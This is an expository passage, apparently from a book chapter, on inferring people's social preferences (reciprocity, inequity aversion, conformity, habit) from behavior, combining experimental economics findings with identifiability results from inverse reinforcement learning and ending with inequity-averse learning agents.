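As in the ordinary ultimatum game, fear of rejection could explain most of the proposers' choices. Of the 45 proposers, 31 chose 5–5 over 8–2, and 5–5 paid slightly better on average. All 45 chose 8–2 over 10–0, which 40 responders would have rejected. The clearest evidence of concern for the other player comes from the 12 proposers who chose 2–8 over 8–2, since 8–2 would have earned them three times as much on average.

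### Why the learner needs to know what people believe

Matthew Rabin built intentions into a utility function in 1993. In a simplified notation, Ana's utility when she plays against Ben is

U = x + K̂·(1 + K)

where x is her own payoff, K̂ is how kind she believes Ben is being to her, and K is how kind she is to him. If K̂ is positive, she gains by being kind to Ben. If it is negative, she gains by being unkind.

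We calculate Ben's kindness by subtracting the midpoint between the most and the least he could have given Ana from the payoff he meant her to have, then dividing by the difference between the most and the least. If Ana thinks Ben expected her to accept any offer, the kindness of 8–2 is (2 − 3.5)/3 = −0.5 when he could have offered 5–5, and (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 when the alternative was 10–0. When the alternative was 2–8, the kindness is (2 − 5)/6, which is also −0.5, so the rule doesn't explain why far fewer people rejected 8–2 in that game than in the 5–5 game. Perhaps responders don't blame a proposer much for refusing to take the small share himself.

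How much Ben intended Ana to get depends on what he expected her to do, so Ana needs a belief about his expectation to judge his intention. The gift-exchange experiment that Charness and Haruvy analyze shows how much this can matter. An employee received a wage w and chose an effort e between 0.1 and 1. The employer earned (120 − w)·e, and the employee earned w − 20 minus the cost of the effort, which rose from 0 at the lowest effort to 18 at the highest. A selfish employee would always choose 0.1.

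Whether a wage of 60 is kind depends on what the employee thinks the employer expected in return. If she thinks the employer expected the same effort at any wage, everything above 20 is a gift. If she thinks the employer was trying to buy more effort, the wage may be kind only if it exceeds the most profitable one. Charness and Haruvy couldn't observe these beliefs, so they assumed that every employee compared the wage with 70, which turned out to be the most profitable wage in the data.

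They measure the employer's kindness as the wage minus the reference wage, divided by 100. A wage of 60 therefore has a kindness of 0.4 if the reference wage is 20, and −0.1 if it is 70. The employee's own kindness is (e − 0.55)/0.9, where e is her effort, and her utility is her earnings plus the product of the two kindness terms. Suppose we multiply that product by a weight of 50 to put it on the same scale as money. At a wage of 60, an employee whose reference wage is 20 values each extra 0.1 of effort at 50 × 0.4 × 0.1/0.9, or about 2.2. Each extra 0.1 costs her at most 2 until effort reaches 0.8 and 3 after that, so she chooses 0.8. An employee with the same weight but a reference wage of 70 chooses 0.1, just as a selfish employee would.

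So a learner that sees low effort can't tell whether the employee is selfish or thinks the employer was being calculating. High effort is also ambiguous, because a weight of 50 and a perceived kindness of 0.4 have the same effect as a weight of 100 and a perceived kindness of 0.2. Observing the employee at several wages would separate the weight from the perceived kindness if her reference wage stayed fixed. But her opinion of the employer's motives may change with the wage, and she may have some goodwill toward the employer however he treats her.

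Cox and colleagues avoid beliefs about beliefs by letting a person's attitude respond directly to what the other person did. In one of their applications, the weight on the other's payoff is

θ = θ₀ + a·(m − m₀)

Here θ₀ is general goodwill, m is the most the person can secure after the other's move, m₀ is the level they regard as neutral, and a is the strength of reciprocity. The model was fitted to 220 pairs of choices from a market experiment in which one firm picked its output before the other. Second movers often produced more than would have maximized their own profit, which hurt the first mover. This overproduction was more pronounced when the first mover had produced a lot. The estimate of a was clearly positive.

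However, Cox and colleagues could not separate goodwill (θ₀) from the neutral level (m₀). Suppose a is 0.01. A person with goodwill of 0.2 and a neutral level of 60 then has a θ of 0.01m − 0.4, as does a person with no goodwill and a neutral level of 40. The first is well disposed toward others and expects a lot from them, while the second is indifferent to others and expects less. The experiment can show that both respond to how others treat them, but it can't distinguish between them.

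### What partial identification looks like

Data that can't establish the exact strength of a motive may still rule out most values, which economists call partial identification. Bellemare and Sebald (2019), in *Measuring Belief-Dependent Preferences without Information about Beliefs*, used this approach to measure reciprocity among 2,155 members of a Danish internet panel.

In the main games, player A could either end the game, which gave A 45 kroner and B 30, or let B decide. B could then take 210 and leave A with 30, or take 150 and leave A with 60, 90 or 120, depending on the game. The share of B-players who took the 210 fell from 47.9 percent when the other option left A with 60 to 34.5 percent when it left A with 120.

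Some of these choices could have been mistakes, so Bellemare and Sebald gave another group of B-players games in which their choice affected only their own payoff. Reciprocity gives no reason to take less money in those games, so the choices there show how often people pick the lower payoff by mistake. Given that error rate, the average B-player in the first main game must have valued something about helping A at about 64 kroner, which offset the 60 kroner they lost by doing so.

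If that something was reciprocity, it equals a weight φ times A's perceived kindness times the difference B's choice makes to A. In the model, the last factor is 60, because helping counts as 30 kroner of kindness and refusing counts as 30 kroner of unkindness. Perceived kindness depends on what B thinks A expected B to earn, which must lie between 150 and 210. Suppose B regards the midpoint between that figure and the 30 kroner from ending the game as the fair payoff. Perceived kindness is then between 60 and 90, and

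64/(60 × 90) ≤ φ ≤ 64/(60 × 60)

so φ is between 0.012 and 0.018. Nobody had to report a belief to get this range.

The upper limit depends on the assumption about the fair payoff. If B might think it fair to receive everything A expected B to earn, perceived kindness could be zero, and φ could be arbitrarily large. Without such an assumption, the data show only that φ is at least 0.006. Bellemare and Sebald conclude that researchers should put more effort into learning how people judge fair treatment and somewhat less into measuring their beliefs about beliefs.

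People may not report those beliefs accurately when asked. The B-players who called themselves selfish were more likely to take the 210 if they thought A expected it, although such beliefs shouldn't matter to a selfish person. They may have assumed that others thought as they did, or adjusted their answers to justify their choices. Estimates of φ that used the stated beliefs still fell within the ranges, which suggests that the distortion was small in this experiment.

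A narrow range for φ doesn't show that reciprocity caused the choices. In the first game, helping A also reduced the gap between the players from 180 to 90, so an inequity-averse B would help too. Bellemare and Sebald fitted a model of guilt as well, in which B dislikes disappointing A. The model implied that people would give up at least 2.14 kroner to avoid disappointing A by one krone, which Bellemare and Sebald considered implausible. Only about 3 percent of B-players named guilt as their motive. When the analysis kept only those who named reciprocity, the range for φ rose to between 0.019 and 0.028. But people named their motives after choosing, so some may have picked the most flattering explanation.

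The same φ also doesn't fit every game. When A's larger payoff was 90 instead of 60, the range for φ was 0.006 to 0.009, which doesn't overlap with the range at 60. Reciprocity seems to grow more slowly than the amount of help B can give, so a learner that estimated φ in one game would overestimate reciprocity in another where A has more at stake.

### Measuring both motives in the same people

*The Many Faces of Human Sociality* (Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk, 2018) reports an experiment designed to estimate distributional preferences and reciprocity together. Students in Zurich made 117 choices, each between two divisions of money, and faced the same choices again three months later. The main analysis covers the 160 who completed both sessions and answered consistently enough.

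Thirty-nine of the choices were dictator games. In the other 78, the student also chose between two divisions, but only after the other player had given up a third. In one game, the other player could have imposed 550 for the student and 530 for themselves. Instead, they let the student choose either 1,050 for the student and 270 for the other player, or 690 and 390, which left the student better off at the other player's expense. Other games had an unkind first move, which left the student worse off. If a student chooses differently between the same two divisions after such a move, Bruhin and colleagues attribute the change to reciprocity. No game had a randomly chosen first move, though, so the change could partly reflect a shift in what payoff the student considers normal.

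Their utility function is the weighted form from the last section, (1 − w)·x + w·y. The weight w starts at σ when the student is behind and ρ when the student is ahead, and kind or unkind treatment adds a fixed amount. Rather than choosing the types in advance, Bruhin and colleagues used a method that groups people with similar choices. Three groups gave the clearest classification. These are the estimates from the first session:

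| Type | Share | σ (behind) | ρ (ahead) | Added after kindness | Added after unkindness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly altruistic | 40.5% | 0.159 | 0.463 | 0.151 | −0.053 |
| Moderately altruistic | 47.4% | 0.065 | 0.130 | −0.001 | −0.027 |
| Averse to being behind | 12.1% | −0.437 | −0.147 | 0.170 | −0.077 |

Only the first two numbers are clearly positive for the moderate altruists, and only σ is clearly different from zero for the people averse to being behind.

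A person with weight w will pay up to w/(1 − w) to give the other player one unit. A strong altruist who is ahead would therefore pay up to 86 cents to give a dollar, or up to $1.59 if the other player had been kind. If giving a dollar costs a dollar, the strong altruist would give only if the other player had been kind. A moderate altruist would pay at most 15 cents, with or without kindness. Half the students might therefore look selfish to a learner whose data never included a cheap way for them to help.

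Across the whole sample, distributional preferences mattered much more than reciprocity. When ahead, the average student would pay about 33 cents to give the other person a dollar, and at most 50 cents if that person had been kind. Three months later, the groups had similar sizes and preferences, and 76 percent of the students were still in the same group. Positive reciprocity was the least stable preference. Its average estimate fell from 0.072 to 0.029, while the distributional weights and negative reciprocity barely changed. Of the 19 students who were averse to being behind in the first session, only nine were in that group in the second session.

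Bruhin and colleagues then used the second-session estimates to predict what the same students did in new games. In ten trust games, a student could repay someone who had trusted them, at a cost that varied from game to game. Personality, cognitive ability and demographic details explained 5.9 percent of the variation in these decisions. Adding predictions based on the three types raised this to 34.9 percent. Using predictions from a separate model of each student instead gave 34.3 percent. In games where students could reward or punish another player, the three figures were 3.5, 26.7 and 25.1 percent.

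This is encouraging for a learner with little data about each person. It is less encouraging for Russell's hope of an individual model for everyone, because even with 117 choices per student, the individual models did no better on their own. Combining them with the types helped slightly, so they contained some real information about individuals.

The main prediction errors involved reciprocity. The model predicted that students averse to being behind would never repay trust, but they often did when it cost them little. Both altruistic types punished unkind choices when the model predicted they wouldn't. Bruhin and colleagues suspect that kindness and hostility were more obvious in the new games. Their model treats every kind act as equally kind, but when students rated a sample of the kind moves from one to five, the average ratings ranged from 3.8 to 4.8. A learner that applies a reciprocity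 estimate to a new situation therefore also has to predict how kind the other person's behavior will seem.

The estimates come from students, and the dictator games never offered them an equal split. Bruhin and colleagues say this may be why they found no inequity-averse group, even though that type is common in broader samples.

### Reciprocity or conformity among Colombian fishers

Different motives can also lead to different behavior when people share a common-pool resource, where each person gains by taking more but the group does better if everyone holds back. In *What motivates common pool resource users?*, Vélez, Stranlund and Murphy (2009) ran experiments in three regions of Colombia that depend on a local fishery. They derived how much a person would take, given what others take, if that person combined self-interest with altruism, reciprocity, inequity aversion or a wish to conform.

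The working-paper version, *What Motivates Common Pool Resource Users* (2005), reports that people took less than pure self-interest predicts but more than was best for the group. Conformity best described the average strategy, with people taking more when others did. The estimates were inconsistent with altruism, reciprocity and inequity aversion.

Conformity is easy to confuse with reciprocity. A fisher who cuts back when the neighbors do may be returning a favor or copying them. The students in Bruhin and colleagues' experiment each faced one anonymous partner and had no group to imitate, so the experiment couldn't have detected conformity. A learner whose only candidate motives were altruism and reciprocity would probably have attributed the fishers' behavior to one of them.

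The Colombian result concerns average strategies, so it doesn't show that reciprocity is absent among fishers. In Zurich, the average student put a positive weight on the other player's payoff in both positions, but a minority would pay to make a richer player poorer. Similarly, some fishers may be reciprocators even if the average fisher isn't.

### Repaying kindness or investing in it

People who deal with each other repeatedly have a selfish reason to return favors. Ana may help Ben so that he will help her later, and stop if he stops. To an observer, she looks like someone who rewards kindness and punishes unkindness.

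Cox and colleagues distinguish this kind of investment from reciprocity, by which they mean that a person enjoys benefiting a friend whether or not it pays off later. The two motives lead to different choices when Ana can expect nothing more from Ben, a situation experimenters can create in several ways.

The simplest way to keep people from acting for the sake of their reputation is to have them interact only once. In the ultimatum games, the responder moves last and has no later round in which to profit from a tough reputation. When an experiment needs several rounds, the experimenter can change the pairs between rounds. Charness and Haruvy analyze sessions of ten rounds in which, with few exceptions, no employee met the same employer twice.

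In a single-blind experiment, participants are anonymous to each other, so they can't build a reputation with their partners, but the experimenter can see who chose what. In a double-blind experiment, the experimenter can't link choices to people either. Cox and colleagues describe work by James Cox and Cary Deck with 692 participants in eleven treatments. Cox and Deck found significant positive reciprocity in a trust game under single-blind conditions but not under double-blind conditions. They also found no significant negative reciprocity in a double-blind version of the game with 8–2 and 5–5 offers, after using other treatments to account for distributional preferences. Some apparent reciprocity may therefore come from wanting to look good to the researcher. But a non-significant result doesn't show that the motive is absent, and the double-blind procedure may itself change how participants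 behave.

A third option is to let the same people interact repeatedly and tell them which round is the last. Helping in that round can't bring any return in a later one. Earlier rounds are less informative, because a selfish player may keep helping for a while if they think their partner is a reciprocator. A sharp drop in help between the last two rounds suggests investment, while steady help suggests reciprocity or altruism. The experimenter still has to vary the partner's earlier behavior to tell reciprocity from altruism.

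Even these designs can't rule out habit. Someone who has spent a lifetime among neighbors and coworkers may return a stranger's favor without considering that they will never meet again. In that case the person isn't calculating a future benefit, but the habit may have developed because returning favors usually brings one.

A learner trained only on everyday behavior lacks most of these controls. Ana knows the people she helps most often and expects to see them again, and others may hear about what she does. The data rarely show what her friends could have done instead, and they almost never include the same favor both when a friend chose to do it and when it happened by chance.

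Ordinary life has some natural last rounds, in which the other person will have no chance to return a favor. Ana might help a coworker who is about to retire to another country, or leave a generous tip on the final day of a trip. These cases are informative but unusual, and other motives could explain what she does. The coworker may be an old friend, and Ana may tip well because she is enjoying herself. She may also expect her remaining colleagues to notice how she treats someone who is leaving.

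## How much of a person's reward function does behavior determine?

A learner can't fully recover Ana's reward function even if it is given how often she takes each action in every situation she can get into, how her actions change her situation, her discount factor γ and her rationality parameter k.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out how much of a reward function each kind of data leaves undetermined by asking which changes to the function would not alter the data.

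### What Boltzmann-rational choices leave open

R(s, a, s′) is the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. Skalse and colleagues prove that the choices of a Boltzmann-rational person determine R except for two kinds of change.

The better known of these is potential shaping. Pick any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and replace the reward with

R(s, a, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

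Over a history that runs through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the added terms come to

[γ·Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ·[γ·Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Everything cancels except the potential of the starting state, which is the same whatever Ana does next. (If the history ends, the final state must have a potential of zero.) Every action available in a state therefore gains or loses the same amount. The differences between actions don't change, and neither do the Boltzmann probabilities.

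The other change, redistribution over next states, matters when an action has an uncertain outcome. It raises the reward for some outcomes and lowers it for others while keeping the average fixed. Suppose Ana can mail Ben five dollars, and the post loses one letter in five. She mails the money 73 percent of the time. With k = 1, this shows that mailing is worth 1 more to her than keeping the money, averaged over the two outcomes. At least three motives fit:

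| What Ana values | Reward if the letter arrives | Reward if it is lost | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having sent the money | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben having the money | 1.25 | 0 | 1 |
| Ben's disappointment | 0 | 5 | 1 |

The last motive is absurd as psychology, but it fits her choices as well as the others do.

In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) use a simple count to show how much of the reward shaping leaves undetermined. Their model of noisy choice is slightly different, and the reward depends only on the state and the action. With 100 states and two actions in each, there are 200 rewards to find, but behavior provides only 100 independent numbers because the two action probabilities in each state sum to one. One number per state therefore remains undetermined, however much behavior the learner observes.

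They also prove what the free numbers are. Choose any value v(s) for each state, meaning how good it is for Ana to be there once everything that follows is taken into account. Exactly one reward function then fits both these values and her behavior:

reward(s, a) = (1/k)·log P(a in s) + v(s) − γ·(average v of the next state)

Ana's behavior therefore can't show how much of an action's appeal comes from the act itself and how much from what she expects afterward. Rawat and Rust (2026) point to an extreme case in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If v is zero everywhere and k is 1, the reward for each action is the logarithm of its probability, and this reward fits her behavior perfectly.

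The Ana who wanted a favor later gave five dollars in front of a neighbor 73 percent of the time, so her logarithmic reward is −0.31 for giving and −1.31 for keeping. The favor itself has a reward of zero. A learner that settled on this reward would conclude that Ana likes giving for its own sake, although her motive was reputation.

### A selfish reward with a fairness term

Shaping can also add a fairness term to the reward of someone who doesn't care about fairness. Let D be the gap between Ana's and Ben's money, and let the potential be Φ = −β·D, where β is the weight on being ahead from Fehr and Schmidt's formula. If Ana cares only about her own money, the shaped reward is

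money gained − β·(γ·D′ − D)

where D is the gap before her action and D′ the gap after it. When γ is close to 1, this is her own gain minus a penalty for widening the gap, or plus a bonus for narrowing it. An engineer who read the formula would probably call it inequity aversion.

Suppose β is 0.6 and γ is 0.9. Ana and Ben start with nothing, and then Ana receives ten dollars. She can keep it all or give Ben five dollars immediately. If she keeps it, she can still give him five on a later day.

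| What Ana does | Selfish reward, day by day | Shaped reward, day by day | Discounted total under either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps ten for good | 10, 0, 0, … | 4.6, 0.6, 0.6, … | 10 |
| Gives five at once | 5, 0, 0, … | 5, 0, 0, … | 5 |
| Keeps ten, gives five the next day | 10, −5, 0, … | 4.6, 1, 0, … | 5.5 |

On the first day, the shaped reward is higher for giving, by 5 to 4.6. Opening a gap of ten reduces Ana's reward that day by 0.6 × 9, or 5.4. On each later day that the gap stays at ten, the extra term adds −0.6 × (9 − 10), or 0.6. The discounted sum of these later bonuses is 5.4, which cancels the first day's loss.

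The shaped reward for the second day is misleading in the same way. If Ana hands over five dollars then, her shaped reward for the day is 1, compared with 0.6 for keeping the money. But keeping it also preserves the later bonuses, which brings its total value to 6, or 5 more than handing it over. The difference is also 5 under the selfish reward. With k = 1, the predicted chance that Ana gives is less than 1 percent on either day under both rewards.

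Actual inequity aversion would change Ana's behavior. If we remove γ from the formula, the reward becomes money gained − 0.6·(D′ − D). Keeping ten for good is then worth 10 − 6 = 4, because no later bonuses make up for the penalty. Giving five at once is worth 5, so Ana prefers to share. The formulas for a selfish person and a fair one differ only in whether D′ is multiplied by 0.9.

A gap term in a learned reward is therefore not by itself evidence of a fairness motive. One also has to check whether the person ever gets the penalty back. Even when the motive is real, behavior can show that Ana dislikes inequality without showing whether it bothers her once or continually. She would act the same whether she lost 0.6 once for every dollar of gap that opens or about 0.067 per dollar on every later day that the gap lasts.

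### Perfect choosers and places they never go

A Boltzmann-rational person's mistakes help the learner, because their frequency shows how much better one option is than another. A person who always chooses the best action reveals much less. Skalse and colleagues prove that such behavior leaves open every reward R₂ for which there is some set of state values Ψ with

average of [R₂(s, a, s′) + γ·Ψ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

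and with equality for exactly those actions that were best under the true reward. In other words, one can assign the states any values at all, as long as the best actions achieve those values and the other actions fall short. How far short doesn't matter. In the simple dictator game, a perfect chooser gives half with a β of 0.51 or 0.99.

A constant reward, which makes all behavior equally good, is an even less informative candidate. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) points out that no experiment can rule out a constant reward for someone who always chooses optimally. Skalse and colleagues' theorem excludes it only by assuming that the person takes every equally good action at least some of the time.

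So far the learner has known what Ana would do in every state, but a real learner sees only what she does in the states she enters. If Ana is Boltzmann-rational, she occasionally tries every action, so only the states she cannot reach remain hidden. For example, if she is richer than Ben whatever she does, then α, the weight she puts on having less than him, never affects her choices.

Behavior also reveals little about the states a perfect chooser avoids. Suppose Ana always crosses the street before she reaches a charity collector. If they met, she might give generously and regret it, or refuse and feel ashamed. The learner can infer only that meeting the collector isn't worth more to her than crossing the street. Almost any reward for the meeting within that limit would fit her behavior.

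### When the ambiguity does no harm

A defender of preference learning can reply that the machine only needs to act well for Ana, which may not require identifying her true reward. If the same action is best under every reward that fits the data, the machine can use any of them. Skalse and colleagues call this ambiguity tolerance and show that it often holds. In a fixed environment, a reward learned from Boltzmann-rational choices is enough to compute the best policy. A machine managing the ten dollars for a selfish Ana would keep them under either reward in the table.

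This is a good answer for some purposes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that a learner can imitate someone without knowing the person's true intentions, but needs to know them to understand the person's motives. Russell's machine has to do more than imitate Ana, since it has to act for her in new situations.

Suppose the post in the letter example becomes perfectly reliable. Mailing the money is now worth 1 to Ana if she values having sent it, 1.25 if she wants Ben to have it, and 0 if she enjoys his disappointment. The learner could also have settled on a reward that gives any other value. For any number L, let the reward be L when the letter arrives and 5 − 4L when it is lost. Under the old post, the average reward for mailing the money was 0.8·L + 0.2·(5 − 4L) = 1, so this reward fits her past choices perfectly.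 With the reliable post, mailing the money is worth L.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If an action's outcome probabilities differ even slightly between the old environment and the new one, then for any expected value, some reward function fits all the old behavior and gives the action that value in the new environment. The learner's guess about the action's value there therefore depends entirely on its built-in bias toward some reward functions over others.

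The theorem describes the worst case. After a small change in circumstances, a reward function can do much damage only if its values are extreme. If the share of letters lost in the post falls only from 20 to 19 percent, a reward function that makes mailing worth −3 after the change has to assign −79 to arrival and 321 to loss. A learner that limits the size of rewards would rule out this function. Large changes can do much damage without such extreme rewards, and a new technology or a move to another country may change a lot at once.

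The theorem also depends on letting the reward vary with the next state. Attaching rewards only to states and actions avoids redistribution, but shaped rewards then depend on the probabilities of the next states. Rawat and Rust explain that such a reward includes an average over next states, calculated with the original probabilities. When those probabilities change, rewards that used to predict the same behavior no longer do.

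Suppose the learner stored the shaped reward for a selfish Ana's first day as two numbers, 4.6 for keeping the money and 5 for giving half. The city then starts a program that tops up Ben's account to match hers. Keeping the money no longer opens a gap, so there are no later bonuses of 0.6 a day. Without them, giving scores higher than keeping, and the learner gives away five dollars that Ana wanted to prevent a gap that the city would have closed anyway. If the learner had stored the formula with D and D′ instead, it would have calculated 10 for keeping and correctly kept the money.

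### Two environments instead of one

A learner can rule out candidate rewards by observing choices in different environments, if the change in environment exposes differences between the candidates. Cao and colleagues prove that this can sometimes rule out almost all of them. Suppose the learner observes two people with the same reward function, or one person twice, under different discount factors or sufficiently different transition probabilities. Then at most one reward function explains both sets of choices, up to an added constant that doesn't affect behavior.

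The proof uses the formula with v, which gives the reward in each environment from the observed choices and the state values. Because the reward is the same in both environments, the two results must agree for every state and action. With n states and m actions, this gives n·m equations for 2n unknowns, the n state values in each environment. The environments differ enough if these equations determine the state values of at least one environment up to a constant.

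If Ana's patience changes, the learner can rule out her shaped reward, and the fairness term in it, after a handful of choices. Suppose the learner observes a selfish Ana when her discount factor is 0.9 and again when it is 0.5. At 0.5, her real reward still makes keeping ten worth 10 and giving five worth 5, so she gives less than 1 percent of the time. Under the shaped reward, the bonuses after the first day now add only 0.6, so keeping is worth 5.2 and she should give 45 percent of the time.

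If her discount factor had changed only to 0.89, the shaped reward would predict giving 1.1 percent of the time instead of 0.7 percent. The learner would then need many thousands of choices to tell the two rewards apart. Cao and colleagues similarly note that their equations can magnify small errors in the observed frequencies if the environments are too similar.

Amin and Singh let the learner observe a perfect chooser in environments where the learner can set any transition probabilities. If the chooser's reward depends only on the state and is not constant, the learner can recover the reward function up to its scale and an added constant. This takes few experiments, and the number grows only logarithmically.

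Experimental economists already change the environment in this way when they make players anonymous or announce the last round. But the theorems assume that the person's reward stays the same when the environment changes, and social preferences seem to differ between strategic games and dictator games. A learner given data from both kinds of game might find no single reward that fits. That would suggest that the state description leaves out something people care about, such as how the other player has behaved.

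Cao and colleagues' version also assumes that reward depends only on the state and the action. If Ana cares whether her letter arrives, the average reward for mailing it changes with the reliability of the post, and the assumption fails. The learner can fix this if its model includes "Ben has the money" as a state with its own reward.

### What economists assume instead

Economists have worked on the same problem, estimating preferences from sequences of decisions, under the name dynamic discrete choice. Their usual solution, according to Rawat and Rust, is to assume that the reward for one "anchor" action is known in every state. The observed choices then determine the other rewards. Rawat and Rust call this assumption "far from innocuous", because a model with the wrong anchor can fit past behavior perfectly and still mispredict what people do after a change.

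For fairness, the choice of anchor can determine which motive the learner infers. The inequity-averse Ana values keeping ten dollars at 4 and giving five at 5. A researcher might reasonably anchor the reward for keeping the money at 10, the number of dollars she keeps. Giving must then be worth 11, since her choices show a difference of 1. She keeps only five dollars when she gives, so the model attributes the other 6 to pleasure from giving and leaves out her dislike of being ahead.

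The two models make different predictions if someone offers Ana seven dollars to skip the encounter with the stranger. The inequity-averse Ana should usually accept, because the best she can do by staying is 5, while someone who gets 11 from giving should usually stay. A machine with the wrong model would put Ana in situations she'd rather avoid.

Another common assumption is that people have accurate beliefs about the consequences of their actions, but the proposers in the Dutch ultimatum experiment did not. Still, Rawat and Rust cite work showing that some predictions about new environments are the same under every reward that fits the data, so a researcher can sometimes trust the prediction without knowing the motive.

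### Impatient people and people who are still learning

All of these results assume a particular model of how Ana turns rewards into choices. Psychologists have found that people often discount hyperbolically, so a reward's value falls steeply over short delays and more gently over long ones. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate this with a gym membership. Buying it costs 1, exercising one step later costs 16, and the benefit of 30 comes one step after that. If a reward t steps away counts for 1/(1 + t) of its full value, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so the person buys the membership. When the time comes, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person does not exercise.

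Suppose Ana signs up for an afternoon of volunteering instead of the gym, then doesn't go. A learner that assumes ordinary discounting might conclude that she only wanted the credit for signing up. A learner with the right model of her impatience would avoid that mistake, but it still couldn't work out what she would do if she discounted consistently, which is a problem if it is supposed to help her keep to her plans. Skalse and Abate prove that in nearly every environment, many reward functions lead to the same hyperbolic behavior but to different policies for a consistent planner, unless both kinds of discounting treat the first step of delay alike.

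People may also not yet know what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies a learner that watches someone who is still finding out. In the first case it considers, the person's average loss, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks toward zero over time. The learner can do nearly as well as this person by guessing that the person's latest action is the best one, but no method can reliably determine how large the rewards are.

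Suppose Ana moves into a shared house and tries cooking for everyone, cooking for herself and ordering in. After a few months she always cooks for everyone. The learner can infer that she likes this best, but not whether she prefers it by 1 unit of reward or by 100. The size of the difference matters when somebody offers her an extra shift at dinnertime, because it helps determine whether the pay would make up for not cooking for everyone.

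The learner can do better if Ana remains Boltzmann-rational while her estimates of the rewards become accurate. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that it can then count how often she takes each action and convert the frequencies into rewards, with an average error that shrinks toward zero. To do this, it must be given her k and must fix the overall level of the rewards. It also has to wait, because some of her early dinners for the house were experiments and give little evidence of her concern for her housemates.

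### Sharing by mistake or habit

The learner may not know how well Ana pursues what she wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a pair, a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns the reward into behavior and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The learner sees only the resulting policy, p(R).

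Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove that every reward function is compatible with every policy, because for any policy there is a planner that produces it whatever the reward. Suppose Ana splits her winnings with Ben every week. She may value fairness and act on it competently, have no preferences and split from habit, or want to keep everything and be completely incompetent at it. If a planner p and a reward R explain her behavior, then so does the reward −R paired with a planner that treats every reward as p would treat its negative.

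Observing Ana in more environments does not necessarily help. Cao and colleagues' learner could use data from a second environment because it had a correct model of how she made her choices. A learner that treats any planner as possible can always fit her new behavior by attributing more biases to her.

Favoring simpler explanations doesn't reliably rule out the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. Reversing both adds only a few symbols, so the explanation that Ana is competent and values fairness is hardly simpler than the explanation that she is perfectly incompetent and hates it. Explaining her behavior as pure habit may be simpler than either, because it takes little more than a list of what she does. A sensible account must also record which of her actions are mistakes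 and how serious they are. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last step as a conjecture, but the argument about reversal doesn't depend on it.

They conclude that a learner needs assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, which it can't get from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions and suggest that people manage to understand one another because they already share such assumptions. The theorem doesn't show that good assumptions are hard to find. For example, assuming that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want is enough to reject the perfectly incompetent Ana.

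Ordinary habits are harder to exclude. Suppose Ana gives Ben five of her ten dollars 73 percent of the time. She might have a β of 0.6 and a k of 1. Or she might be selfish but share out of habit 73 percent of the time, because she grew up in a family that split everything. The rest of the time, she stops to think and keeps the money. A machine acting for Ana should keep sharing if she cares about fairness, but stop if sharing is just a habit that costs her money.

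Raising the stakes could help the learner tell the selfish Ana from the inequity-averse one. With a hundred dollars, the inequity-averse Ana values keeping the money at 40 and giving half at 50, so she almost always gives. The selfish Ana should give less often than before, because people tend to think harder about larger sums, but the learner has to assume this. If her habit is just as strong at a hundred dollars, she will still give 73 percent of the time, and a learner that expects habits to weaken may mistake this for a noisy kind of fairness. The learner could also watch whether Ana ever asks for the money back. That would suggest she gave it by mistake, unless the request is itself a moment of weakness that she later regrets.

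## What do learning agents with built-in inequity aversion show?

We can't look up whether a real person shares her winnings out of fairness or habit, but we can look up what a simulated agent is rewarded for, because a programmer writes its reward function. We can then compare agents that are penalized for inequality with agents that aren't, and ask what an observer could have inferred from their behavior alone.

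Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, built a dislike of unequal rewards into agents that learn by trial and error. They wanted to explain how groups cooperate, but their results also indicate how clearly a known motive shows in behavior.

### A running total of rewards

Fehr and Schmidt's formula compares payoffs at the end of a game. In a game with many steps, Ana may eat an apple now and Ben may eat one two steps later. Comparing their rewards on each step separately would put Ana a whole apple ahead at first and a whole apple behind later, although they end up with the same. Hughes and colleagues therefore give each player i a running total e, in which old rewards gradually fade:

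eᵢ(t) = γλ·eᵢ(t − 1) + rᵢ(t)

Here rᵢ(t) is the player's reward at step t, γ is the discount factor, and λ controls how quickly the past fades. The agent then learns from its own reward minus the two familiar penalties, which now apply to running totals:

uᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t) − [α/(N − 1)]·Σ max(eⱼ(t) − eᵢ(t), 0) − [β/(N − 1)]·Σ max(eᵢ(t) − eⱼ(t), 0)

N is the number of players, and every agent can see everyone's running total. Suppose there are two players, γλ is 0.9, and Ana has an α of 1 and a β of 0.6:

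| Step | Event | Ana's total | Ben's total | Ana's penalty | Ana's reward after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana eats an apple | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | Nobody eats | 0.9 | 0 | 0.54 | −0.54 |
| 3 | Ben eats an apple | 0.81 | 1 | 0.19 | −0.19 |
| 4 | Nobody eats | 0.73 | 0.9 | 0.17 | −0.17 |

By step 3 each player has had one apple, but Ana counts as slightly behind because hers has partly faded.

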